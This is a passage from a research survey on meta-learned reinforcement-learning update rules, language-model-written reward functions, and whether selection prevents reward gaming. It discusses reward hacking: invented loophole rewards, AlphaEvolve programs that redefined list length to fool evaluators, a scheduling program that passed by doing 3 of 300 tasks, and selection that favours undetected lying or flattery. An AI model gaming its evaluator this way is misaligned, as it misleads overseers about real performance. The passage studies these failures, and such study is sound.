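### Fifteen toy worlds, and what the predictions came to mean

The search used 15 small environments, five of each kind:

- In *tabular grid worlds*, objects worth +1 or −1 stay in the same places for an agent's whole life.
- In *random grid worlds*, the objects change places before each episode.
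- In *delayed chains*, the first action determines a reward at the end. Some versions add random rewards along the way, and one hides the two relevant bits of the agent's input among 20 random ones.

LPG beat A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a value function, on most of these worlds, even though the search's outer loop used A2C to calculate the meta-gradient. In a control version, agents learned ordinary values by a standard method and the search discovered only how to update the policy. This search was more stable, but its rule did much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. LPG's advantage therefore came from having the search also discover what to predict.

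Oh and colleagues froze an agent's policy in a grid world and let LPG update only the predictions, to find out what y represented. Some of the 30 numbers in y became large near objects worth +1, and the high values then spread to neighbouring squares, much as true values do.

They also trained a small network to calculate the true value of a state from y, and tested it in new grid worlds. At a discount factor of 0.995, which gives weight to rewards over roughly 200 steps, this worked almost as well as a standard value estimate. The 30 numbers in y also contained the values for lower discount factors, down to 0.9, or roughly ten steps, which a single value estimate could not supply. The rule had therefore learned to produce a y that holds more information than a value function, without any instruction to predict rewards.

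This test shows that the information is present in y, but not that the rule uses all of it. There is no proof that LPG converges, and its predictions could in principle cycle forever. They did not do so in the grid worlds, where two random starting vectors ended up almost the same.

### From grid worlds to Atari games

Agents trained with LPG then played 57 Atari games, which are far more complex than the environments used in the search. By the end of training, they scored higher than humans on 14 of them. LPG still performed worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on Tutankham, but it learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre policy in Yars' Revenge.

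Oh and colleagues call this a radical generalisation from toy environments, though Atari played a small part in developing the rule. They chose the final version and its settings by performance on two of the 57 games, Breakout and Boxing, and added a baseline to the formula because it slightly improved the Atari scores. These choices can't explain the rule's success on 14 games.

Rules found using more toy environments beat human scores in more games, and adding the delayed chains helped significantly. The paper suggests that a small, well-chosen set of environments might be enough to find a general rule.

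### Searching only among rules that provably improve

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, gave up some of this freedom in return for a guarantee. They searched within a family of algorithms called *Mirror Learning*, which includes PPO. Each algorithm in the family replaces the current policy πₖ with the policy π that maximises

𝔼[A] − 𝔼[D(π)]

The *advantage* A measures how much better an action is than the current policy's average action. D is the *drift function*, a penalty for moving away from the current policy. D must never be negative, and both D and its slope must be zero at π = πₖ.

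The current policy scores zero on this objective because its average advantage and its drift penalty are both zero. The policy that maximizes the objective must therefore score at least zero, and since the penalty can't be negative, that policy's average advantage can't be negative either. So an update never makes the policy worse. The condition on the slope prevents the penalty from cancelling a small improvement, which could stop learning too early. The full theory includes a proof that every algorithm in the family improves steadily and converges to the best possible return.

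The outer loop could therefore try any drift function that met the conditions without losing the guarantee. Lu and colleagues built the conditions into a small neural network. Its inputs were all zero when the policy had not changed, it had no constant terms, and its last layer cut off negative outputs. The guarantee applies to exact maximisation with exact advantages. Real agents estimate advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps, so they only approximate the algorithm in the proof.

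Evolution strategies then optimised the network for the final return of agents on one task, controlling a simulated four-legged Ant. The search started close to PPO's drift function. A search from scratch on five tasks rediscovered part of PPO's method, but the resulting rule performed much worse.

### What the discovered drift function does

Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. With a common setting, PPO stops encouraging a good action once ρ reaches 1.2, and stops discouraging a bad one once ρ falls to 0.8. The discovered function treats the two cases differently. Lu and colleagues plotted it, identified its main features and wrote a formula that reproduces them, which they named Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

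D = max(0, u − 2 tanh(u/2)), with u = (ρ − 1)A, if A ≥ 0

D = max(0, u − 0.6 tanh(u/0.6)), with u = A ln ρ, if A < 0

For a good action, the push to make it more likely fades gradually as ρ rises. At ρ = 1.5, where PPO gives no push, an action with A = 1 still receives 94% of its original push, while one with A = 4 receives only 42%. The larger reduction is sensible because such extreme advantages are often estimation errors.

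The push to lower a bad action's probability eventually reverses. At A = −1 this happens when the action has lost about 44% of its probability, and at A = −2 when it has lost about 30%. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that currently look bad. As a result, policies on the Ant task stayed more varied than under PPO, even without a bonus for variety.

The network had another regular feature, sharp spikes near ρ = 1. Adding them to the formula did not improve performance, and Lu and colleagues think the spikes came from how they built the network.

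Both the network and the formula beat PPO on most of the other simulated bodies, using settings tuned for PPO. They also worked on small versions of Atari games, which have quite different inputs and actions. The formula did as well as the network, which suggests that the two features explain most of the gain. The paper warns that such a rule might overfit to details of the code. The search used one implementation of PPO, which its programmers had optimised for speed rather than for learning from little experience.

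### DiscoRL

A DeepMind team that included several members of the LPG group (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) moved the search from toy worlds to full video games. Their method, DiscoRL, resembles LPG. A *meta-network* sets the loss for the agent's policy and predictions, and a meta-gradient improves this network according to how well a large population of agents performs. The agents make conventional predictions, such as the value of an action, and others with no preset meaning.

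The project page describes two versions of the rule:

| Rule | Environments in the search | Tests on unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The same games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of tasks in three-dimensional rooms. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game that players find very hard, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

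According to the DeepMind team, DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. It also worked in unseen environments with very different perceptions and actions, and for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. This extends the trend seen in LPG with up to 15 toy worlds. The page gives no scores, so it does not show how large these gains were.

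The team also found that the predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy (how undecided the agent would soon be). A conventional value function does not estimate either separately. Information about future entropy could help determine how strongly to change a policy, though the page includes nothing on whether the rule uses it that way.

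*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested how much such predictions matter by running the Disco rule with and without its auxiliary predictions on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. On an 8-by-8 grid, agents without the predictions did equally well in the end, and they adapted slightly faster when the rewards changed during training. On a 16-by-16 grid, removing the predictions lowered the final score by 0.76 on a normalised scale, even when the game stayed the same. Rewards take longer to arrive on the larger grid, so the predictions may help for the same reason as in LPG's delayed chains.

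### An outside test of Disco103

DeepMind released Disco103, and Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. He also trained a rule of his own with DeepMind's procedure. His search used 16 artificial games, whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives average returns for five agents after four million steps:

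| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 outscored DQN on two of the six tasks, and the difference on Seaquest is well within the spread between agents. The most striking result is on Breakout, where the rule did hardly better than an untrained one even though DeepMind had trained it on the standard set of 57 Atari games, which includes Breakout.

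But the conditions differed greatly from those of DeepMind's search. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory and trained for four million steps, while DeepMind's learned from images and trained for 20 to 200 million steps during the search. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Disco103 works in its intended use. It does show that a rule can generalize across games without generalizing across agents and training budgets, and someone with a small training budget may be better off with DQN.

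The amount of computation needed for discovery limits who can improve on this. Gaspard reports that DeepMind's search for Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, and that Disco57 reached its best form after about 34 billion steps. His own search ran for about 225 million steps. GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six tasks but did not beat DQN on any of them, and a single small run can't show whether more training or more varied games would close the gap.

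### Five ways to find a rule

Goldie and colleagues compared search methods on several kinds of learned rule, including LPG, the drift network behind DPO, and *learned optimisers*, which turn each gradient into a change in the agent's weights. *Black-box learning* trains a neural network as the rule, by evolution or by meta-gradient. *Distillation* then trains another network of the same or a smaller size to imitate the first, while *symbolic distillation* searches for a short formula that imitates it. Another method uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose rules as code and revise them based on how well agents learned.

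| Method | Experience needed | Search time | Time to run the rule | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size distillation | None extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller distillation | None extra | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

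The researchers rated interpretability by their own judgment. Symbolic distillation scored lower than one might expect because its formulas contain many unexplained constants, while the language model's ideas come with plain-language descriptions.

The drift functions gave the clearest result on generalisation. Those from the language model did significantly worse than the others in the environments used for the search, but best in new ones. They stayed close to PPO, the algorithm the search started from, and so kept its ability to work across many environments. The result was similar for a version of OPEN, a learned optimiser, with memory. Black-box learning produced a strong but overfitted rule, while the language model's best proposal was very similar to Adam, a standard optimiser, and worked better in new environments. The language model's optimisers also had the advantage of a learning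 rate tuned separately for each test environment, which the black-box ones lacked.

Language models needed a good algorithm to start from, and none existed for LPG, because no published method produces a prediction vector whose meaning isn't set in advance. Given the many inputs of the memoryless version of OPEN, o3-mini often wrote code that failed, and its best proposal performed very badly. Newer models may handle many inputs better.

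Same-size distillation sometimes improved generalisation with little drawback, probably because the copy smooths out the original's quirks. Symbolic distillation rarely helped. When a rule had many inputs, it tended to find formulas that were almost constant, and two of its optimisers produced invalid numbers in new environments. This counts against the idea that short formulas generalise better just because they are short. DPO may have succeeded because people chose which features to keep. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the compute required, so another run might change some of these rankings.

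### Overfitting without gaming

The papers on Evolved Policy Gradients, LPG and DPO, DeepMind's page on DiscoRL, and the comparison by Goldie and colleagues report no gaming, but none describes an experiment designed to detect it. They do report overfitting, which can look similar from outside because a rule with excellent results in the search fails elsewhere.

Suppose that in every training environment, an action's consequences appear within ten steps. A rule that gives no credit to actions more than ten steps before a reward has no disadvantage there, and may even speed up learning because it ignores irrelevant actions. If a new agent uses the rule in a world where the reward comes 50 steps after the action that earns it, the rule never credits that action, so the agent doesn't learn. Its reward and fitness both stay low, whereas an agent that games its reward would collect a lot of it.

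GREMLIN may be a real case. It was trained on artificial games that gave a reward at every step and always ended after 128 steps. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point per step until it swings the arm high enough, which requires building up momentum. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never succeeded, while DQN's were already close to their final score. Four of the five GREMLIN agents learned the task by four million steps. Gaspard suggests that the training games offered few examples of long-term planning, but too little training could also explain the delay.

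A rule can also pick up accidental regularities. LPG processes experience backwards, so information from one episode could affect how it updates the agent's actions in the episode before, even though an action can't cause a reward in the next episode. Where objects never move, an agent that is close to a good object in one episode may well find it in the next, and a rule could come to rely on this. Oh and colleagues therefore cleared the network's memory at the end of every episode. In early tests this improved generalisation, because it made patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

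Whether such overfitting counts as gaming the fitness measure depends on what the experimenters wanted. If they wanted a general algorithm, the outer loop has scored well without producing one. But Oh and colleagues point out that a specialised rule could be better for somebody who cares about only one class of problems. One remedy for overfitting is to keep changing the training environments. Gaspard describes how Jackson and colleagues did this with grid worlds, choosing those where the current rule fell behind a reference algorithm.

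Fixing the reward also hides one kind of gaming. If a game's score has a loophole, an update rule that helps agents find it raises both their reward and the rule's fitness, so the outer loop will favour that rule.

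## Reward functions written and evolved by language models

Niekum's genetic programming changed reward programs at random, whereas a language model can write one from a description of the task and revise it for a reason. In an intermediate step, *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) kept the terms of existing hand-made rewards, such as speed and effort, and searched only for the weights. The search trained up to 1,000 agents per task and used the results so far to choose the next weights. On a simulated humanoid that had to travel as far as possible, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning settings by 489%. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) dropped the fixed terms and had GPT-4 write the reward as code. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 programs and an agent trained on each. GPT-4 then rewrote the best program, using a record of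 how each reward term and the fitness score had changed during training. After five rounds, repeated in five separate runs, the programs beat the task designers' own rewards on 83% of 29 tasks. *REvolve* (2024) used the same kind of loop with human feedback as the fitness measure.

Faust and colleagues also saw a fitness measure produce unwanted behavior in a humanoid that had to stand up. When the outer loop evaluated candidates by the benchmark's standard score, the humanoid ended up repeatedly jumping and falling. When the outer loop used height instead, the humanoid rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling.

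Ma and colleagues print one of GPT-4's programs with its edits, for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep its fingers away. A later edit replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers come closer. Another edit added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, the penalty for a spin rate v above 0.5 is proportional to

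e^(−5(v − 0.5))

The penalty is largest just above the limit and almost zero at v = 1.5, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object very fast. Like the height reward for Acrobot, a program with this loophole can survive the search if the trained agents never use it.

### A loophole in a reward program

Here is an invented example. A robot has to reach a goal 6 metres away. It moves 0.25 metres per step, and an episode ends when it arrives or after 200 steps. A language model proposes this reward:

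```python
def reward(old_distance, new_distance, arrived):
    progress = max(0, old_distance - new_distance)
    bonus = 5 if arrived else 0
    return progress + bonus
```

The `max` removes the penalty for stepping backward. This looks sensible, since the robot may have to step back to let somebody pass, but it also lets the robot earn more by pacing than by reaching the goal. A robot that goes straight to the goal collects 6 for progress and 5 for arriving, or 11 in total. A robot that paces back and forth for 200 steps takes 100 forward steps and collects 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 9.3 for going straight to the goal and 10.9 for pacing.

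The revision changes one line:

```python
    progress = old_distance - new_distance
```

Each backward step now cancels the reward for a forward step, as in Ackley and Littman's reward for changes in evaluation. Pacing back and forth earns nothing, or about 0.1 with discounting, and the direct route is as good as before.

Suppose the model then adds a safety term of 0.2 for every step on which nobody is within a metre of the robot. The robot can now stand in an empty corner for the whole episode and collect 40, while the direct route brings at most 15.8. A penalty for being near people, instead of a bonus for being far from them, would remove this incentive. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

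In both cases the agent exploits the reward code. A search that trains an agent on each program can detect this, because a robot that paces or hides never reaches its destination. But training takes a lot of computation, so researchers also score programs with stand-ins for the fitness measure that take less. This allows a second kind of gaming, since a program can score well on the stand-in and still be a bad reward.

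### EvoNav's seed program and its mutations

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evaluation. A simulated robot must cross a 12-by-12-metre square among up to 20 people, who avoid each other but not the robot. An episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits someone or runs out of time. OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120B writes the reward programs.

The search starts from a simple seed program. It gives 10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision, and otherwise

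2 × (distance from the start one step ago − length of the latest step)

Zhao and colleagues say the seed follows a template with a term such as the negative distance to the goal, but the printed formula does not include the goal. Under that formula, a robot standing still 5 metres from its starting point would collect a reward of 10 on every step, as much as it gets once for reaching the goal. The printed program also takes the robot's radius from a list that holds only its two coordinates, so it uses the y-coordinate as the radius. These may be misprints, and the language model is free to rewrite any part of the seed.

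The model first writes eight variants. To *mutate* a program, it receives the code and a short note on a weakness, and is told to make a minimal, precise change. For *crossover*, it receives two programs and has to combine the safety features of one with the efficient movement that the other encourages. Occasionally it writes a new candidate from scratch to keep the population varied. The notes accumulate over generations, so later edits can draw on earlier results.

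### Scoring a reward without training an agent

The first of EvoNav's three stages scores each candidate reward program without training an agent. Zhao and colleagues use 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten different robot trajectories of about 200 frames. At each frame, a fixed rule ranks the ten trajectories, with success above progress and progress above collision. A second ranking orders them by the total reward the candidate program has given each one so far. The program's score is the average agreement between the two rankings over all frames and scenarios.

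The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For n trajectories without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a trajectory's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Suppose the rule ranks four trajectories A, B, C, D, and the reward ranks them A, C, B, D. B and C are each one place off, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

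Each generation takes only minutes on an ordinary processor, and the search runs for ten generations. But the score depends entirely on the recorded behaviour. If no recorded robot paces back and forth, the flawed program from the invented example could rank the trajectories almost perfectly. The agent would find the loophole only when it trained on the program.

A good ranking also doesn't ensure that an agent can learn from the reward. Singh and colleagues' reward of 1 per worm would rank finished lifetimes perfectly, but their agent learned almost nothing from it. Candidates could score highly in the first stage just by reproducing the fixed rule.

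The measured benefit of this stage was small. Policies trained on its rewards reached the goal in 90.1% of episodes, compared with 89.4% for policies trained on the hand-made reward of an earlier system, CrowdNav++. Zhao and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is about as large as the reported spread of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

### From small policies to full training

In the second stage, each of the eight programs trains a small policy from scratch for 8,000 steps. The policy then plays 50 short episodes, and the language model revises the program based on the success rate, travel time, path length, distance from people, and time spent intruding on positions people were about to occupy. This cycle runs 16 times. The 128 training runs take about a million steps in total, a tenth as many as a single run in the third stage.

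The third stage trains full-size policies for 10 million steps and tests each on 500 episodes, in three rounds. At the end of both stages, the language model ranks the programs by weighing the measurements against each other, without a fixed formula.

Zhao and colleagues compared the result with Eureka and with CARD, another language-model method, which filters candidates before training. The policies had the same network and training procedure and differed only in their rewards. The table shows the harder setting, in which people vary in size and speed and may change their destination on the way:

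| Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time intruding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's reward led to the most successes and the fewest collisions. But the robot also spent almost twice as much time in places where people were about to walk as with the hand-made reward. In the easier setting, the share of time nearly tripled, from 3.1% to 8.9%. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the evolved behaviour with a scene in which the robot stays farther from people, but on average it kept slightly less distance, 0.42 against 0.44.

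All three language-model methods show this increase. In EvoNav, the model received the intrusion figures while revising the rewards, so missing data does not explain it. But nothing specified how much more intrusion was acceptable for a higher success rate, and a robot that passes close to people can reach its goal more often. Success rate is therefore an incomplete fitness measure if people are meant to feel comfortable around the robot. The paper reports no test for gaming, so it is unclear whether the evolved rewards encouraged the close passes or only failed to prevent them.

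The stages are useful only if programs that rank high early also rank high after full training. Zhao and colleagues say they check this with rank correlations between the stages, but they present a plot in which the distribution of performance looks similar in all three. The distributions could look similar even if the best programs in one stage became the worst in the next. The success rates are more informative. Rewards from the first two stages already gave a success rate of 92.9%, and the last stage raised it only to 93.2%. The last stage also reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

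The staging does save money. A search cost $4.81 by the paper's estimate, against $18.02 for CARD.

### Three roles in R²E

Eureka returns the best program found in any round, but it revises only the best program from the latest round, so after a bad round it continues from a worse program. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the five best programs found so far and gives the language model three roles. As *Explorer*, the model is given two of the stored programs and has to write something different. As *Guardian*, it makes careful changes to the best program to make training more stable. As *Evolver*, it combines two programs and mutates the result. Each round produces 16 candidates. The Explorer writes 12 of them in the second round and none in the fifth.

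On one robot-hand task, the Explorer's programs scored an average of 4.9, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. Chang and colleagues found that removing any of the roles lowered performance.

R²E scored higher than Eureka on all six tasks in a comparison that used a common robot simulator and the same language model, Qwen3-Max, for both. On a scale where 0 is the result of training on a sparse task signal and 1 is the result of training on the designers' own reward, R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. Most of this gap comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The designers' reward did so badly there that R²E scored 8.1 and Eureka 3.1. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 for R²E and 1.13 for Eureka, so R²E's typical advantage is much smaller than the six-task averages suggest.

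Chang and colleagues instruct the Explorer and the Guardian to avoid reward hacking, a common name for gaming a reward. They also print the programs from a task in which two hands lift a pot by its handles. The first programs led to no successes. The Explorer then added a bonus for upward speed while the pot is still low, with no upper limit and no penalty for moving down. With the printed weights, holding the pot still at the goal earns at most 5.0 per step. Shaking it up and down just below the goal could earn more if the hands moved it faster than about 2.3 metres per second.

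The Guardian capped the rewarded speed and reduced the weight of the bonus. Chang and colleagues say that the tighter limits should prevent exploitation. The bonus still ignores downward movement, as the invented program did before its revision, but with the new weights rapid shaking yields at most about 3.8 per step, too little to make it worthwhile. There is no report of a policy that shook the pot. The example shows a language model closing a possible loophole before training, but not how often the instruction works.

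### Programs that fooled their evaluators

The clearest reports of gaming come from a related kind of search, which evolves solutions rather than reward functions. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to evolve programs that solve mathematical and technical problems. No agent learns from these programs, so the only thing to game is the fitness measure, an evaluation function that the user writes and the system can't change.

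Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one experiment, a program created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant. If an evaluation function measures a solution by the length of its list, a list of three items could then be counted as having a million, even though the function's own code hasn't changed.

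The system included a critique agent to catch such tricks. Before a search began, this language model checked the experiment for weaknesses the developers had seen before. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, it was effective at finding common weaknesses, but new tricks still often emerged during searches. One user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study relies on interviews and messages and doesn't count cases of cheating, so it can't show how much the critique agent reduced them.

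The mathematicians usually found the flaws by running a search and looking at the results, then restarted with a stricter evaluation. Sometimes they also had to make the evaluation more lenient. One user wanted a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape, but a score that credited only complete solutions couldn't guide the search towards one. Partial credit would help, though the user warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting them all. A team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Reward shaping involves the same trade-off, but here it affects the fitness measure.

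A reward search is less exposed to tricks like the false list when it trains an agent on each reward program, because the program then affects the score only through the agent's behaviour, which separate code measures. EvoNav's first stage lacks this separation because it ranks trajectories by the numbers each program returns.

### How much of the success is due to evolution

Luck may explain some of the good rewards that are presented as the product of evolution in these systems. A language model may write a good program on its first try, and a search that keeps the best of 80 programs has 80 chances to find one. Measuring what evolution adds requires comparing it with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone.

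In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three evolutionary methods on five problems in mathematics and computer systems. They counted the *tokens* used, which are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary step took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt took 4,000 to 6,000, because the evolutionary prompt includes the current program and some of its predecessors. Earlier comparisons usually allowed both approaches the same number of programs, which let evolution use about six times as many tokens.

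With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of method and problem and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem. That problem asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

Gaming accounted for the largest apparent advantage. In a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, one method seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only three of them, and the evaluator accepted this. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the factor fell to 1.02. Only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with such a program, but selection spread the trick within a run. In the worst case, all 69 of the best programs used it.

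The size of evolution's advantage also depends on the language model. These results come from gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 30% higher than sampling on average over the three systems problems, even when both used the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues had to end the comparison when they ran out of independent samples. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving on most problems, while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution.

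None of the five problems involved designing a reward, where the costs are different. Zhao and colleagues estimate that each EvoNav search cost $0.21 for the language model and $4.60 for training. Using fewer tokens would save little, because each sampled reward would still require training an agent. A fair test would therefore give evolved and independently sampled rewards the same number of training runs. For R²E, this would mean comparing its 80 evolved programs with 80 independent ones, which Chang and colleagues did not do. Their scores on a walking task rose from 4.8 after the first 16 programs to 7.3 after 80, but some of that increase would have come from the extra attempts alone.

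The robot-hand task offers some evidence that revision helped. The best of the 16 unguided programs in the first round scored 16.6, while the Guardian's programs averaged 18.8. If the two figures are on the same scale, a typical revision did better than the best first attempt.

Some of the success may also come from the language model's training data. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4's training data was unlikely to contain much about their tasks, because the benchmarks appeared around or after its September 2021 cutoff. Chang and colleagues used the same two benchmarks with a much newer model, whose training data may have included the designers' rewards and the ones Eureka produced. This would not explain R²E's lead over Eureka, since both used Qwen3-Max, but the possibility makes it harder to tell whether a search discovered a good reward or started from one the model had memorized.

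## Whether selecting the reward function prevents gaming

There is a simple argument that selection protects against gaming. If agents can raise a reward while their fitness falls, agents that learn from that reward will have low fitness, so the outer loop will discard the reward. Several searches discarded such rewards, including ones that led agents to drink too much or to open boxes without eating. The optimal reward theorem supports the argument, since the best reward in a set that includes the fitness-based reward can't do worse than the fitness-based reward. The learners that gave up mating are not a counterexample, because evolution could not change their reward.

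But the outer loop only compares candidates, so a reward function that leads an agent to waste part of its lifetime can still win if all the others lead to more waste. Selection can therefore limit the damage from gaming but does not rule it out. Even this limit depends on four conditions: the fitness measure captures what people want, any exploit appears within the tested lifetime, the agents and environments the reward function is later used with resemble those in the search, and selection is strong enough to weed out reward functions whose exploits lower fitness.

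### A fitness measure that captures what people want

If the fitness measure has a flaw, selection favours the candidates that exploit it, as the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve found when programs scored well without solving the problem. Some flaws are hard to avoid because a program can score only what it detects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when someone detects the lie. A fitness measure can also penalise only the lies it detects, so if lying helps with the task, the outer loop will select a reward that teaches agents to lie undetected over one that teaches them to be honest.

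Bias in human judges can cause a similar problem. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, models training from human feedback as a process of selection, in which behaviour that judges prefer becomes more common. The training leads to aligned behaviour when the judges are unbiased but encourages misalignment when they are biased.

A small example shows how little bias this takes. Let x be the share of honest answers, with flattering answers making up the rest. In the standard equation for such a process,

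dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_honest − f_flattering)

where f is the rate at which judges approve each kind of answer. If they approve 60% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones, the honest share falls from 90% to 10% in about 44 units of time. Halving the bias only doubles the time.

### Exploits that pay only late

Suppose the fitness measure is exactly right and counts the food an agent gathers. Reward A leads the agent to gather 1 unit per step. Reward B leads it to build a tool for 20 steps and then gather 3 units per step. Over 10 steps, A scores 10 and B scores 0. Over 100 steps, A scores 100 and B scores 240. The scores are equal at 30 steps, so an outer loop that runs each agent for fewer steps than that will choose A.

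The same effect can hide an exploit. Reward C gives one point for each unit of food the agent picks up, so the agent gathers 3 units per step from the start. After 150 steps, the agent discovers it can drop a pile of ten units in one step and pick it up again in the next. This averages 5 points per step instead of 3, so the agent stops gathering.

| Length of life | Food under A | Food under B | Food under C | Points the agent collects under C |
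|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 240 | 300 | 300 |
| 170 steps | 170 | 450 | 450 | 550 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2,940 | 450 | 4,700 |

An outer loop that tests agents over lifetimes of 100 steps will choose reward function C. Its records will show no gaming, because reward and fitness are equal in every test. If C is then used for agents that live 1,000 steps, C gives the worst result of the three.

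Trained agents sometimes show the same pattern. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which the true objective rose with the reward at first, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. A good early result can lead an experimenter to trust a reward that fails later. The paper also cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to gaming in five.

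### Agents and environments unlike those in the search

A more capable agent can find the flaw in reward C much sooner. An agent that looks only one action ahead never drops its food on purpose, because dropping earns no points and gathering earns 3. An agent that looks two actions ahead sees that dropping food and picking it up again earns 10 points, while gathering twice earns 6. It starts dropping and picking up food within its first few steps and gathers only about ten units in its whole life. A search that used agents that look only one action ahead could run indefinitely without finding a problem.

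Skalse and colleagues describe a real case in which better learning produced a different kind of behaviour. In Half-Cheetah, a common test in which a simulated two-legged body has to run, a stronger method learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. They conclude that nobody can assume a learner will stay with the mediocre policies it has found so far.

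New environments can also expose a flaw, as happened when an added action let agents reset all their drives. Testing reward functions with stronger learners and altered environments during the search would help, but only for changes the experimenters think of.

### Losses too small or too rare to notice

Chance can hide a small loss of fitness. If fitness varies from life to life with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, and an exploit lowers that average by 2%, the search would need about 800 lives for each of the two reward functions to detect the difference at two standard errors.

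Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If an exploit reduces fitness to zero in one life out of 1,000, it lowers the average by only 0.1%. In a test of 800 lives, it has a 55% chance of occurring at least once. A single occurrence would lower that test's average by about 0.125%, well within the noise. A search that receives only the average would miss the disaster, though a person reading the records might spot it.

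Selection does not have to favour the highest score. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe fitness in nature as a *minimal criterion*, which an organism meets by surviving until it can reproduce, by any means. They use this idea to question whether an agent's goals must fit into a single reward to maximise. Evolution has produced flight, vision and hearing through a single test of survival, without a separate target for any of them.

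Hamidi and Deacon's idea has consequences for gaming, though they do not discuss it. Suppose an animal needs 50 units of food to breed. A reward that lets it gather 60 and waste the rest of its time passes selection as easily as one that leads it to gather 100, so this kind of selection tolerates moderate gaming of the reward. But a candidate gains nothing from an enormous score, which weakens the incentive to exploit a flaw in the fitness measure.

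Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that selection among reward functions could happen within a single brain. They cite a model in which patterns of neural activity spread from one network to another according to how well they solve a problem, and propose that such patterns could represent reward functions. An animal might then discard a harmful reward function during its own life, before the exploit did much damage. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical. This faster selection would also need its own fitness measure, which could be flawed too.

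### When a reward cannot be gamed

It would be safer to find a reward that no agent could game, however long it lived and however well it learned. Skalse and colleagues studied when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

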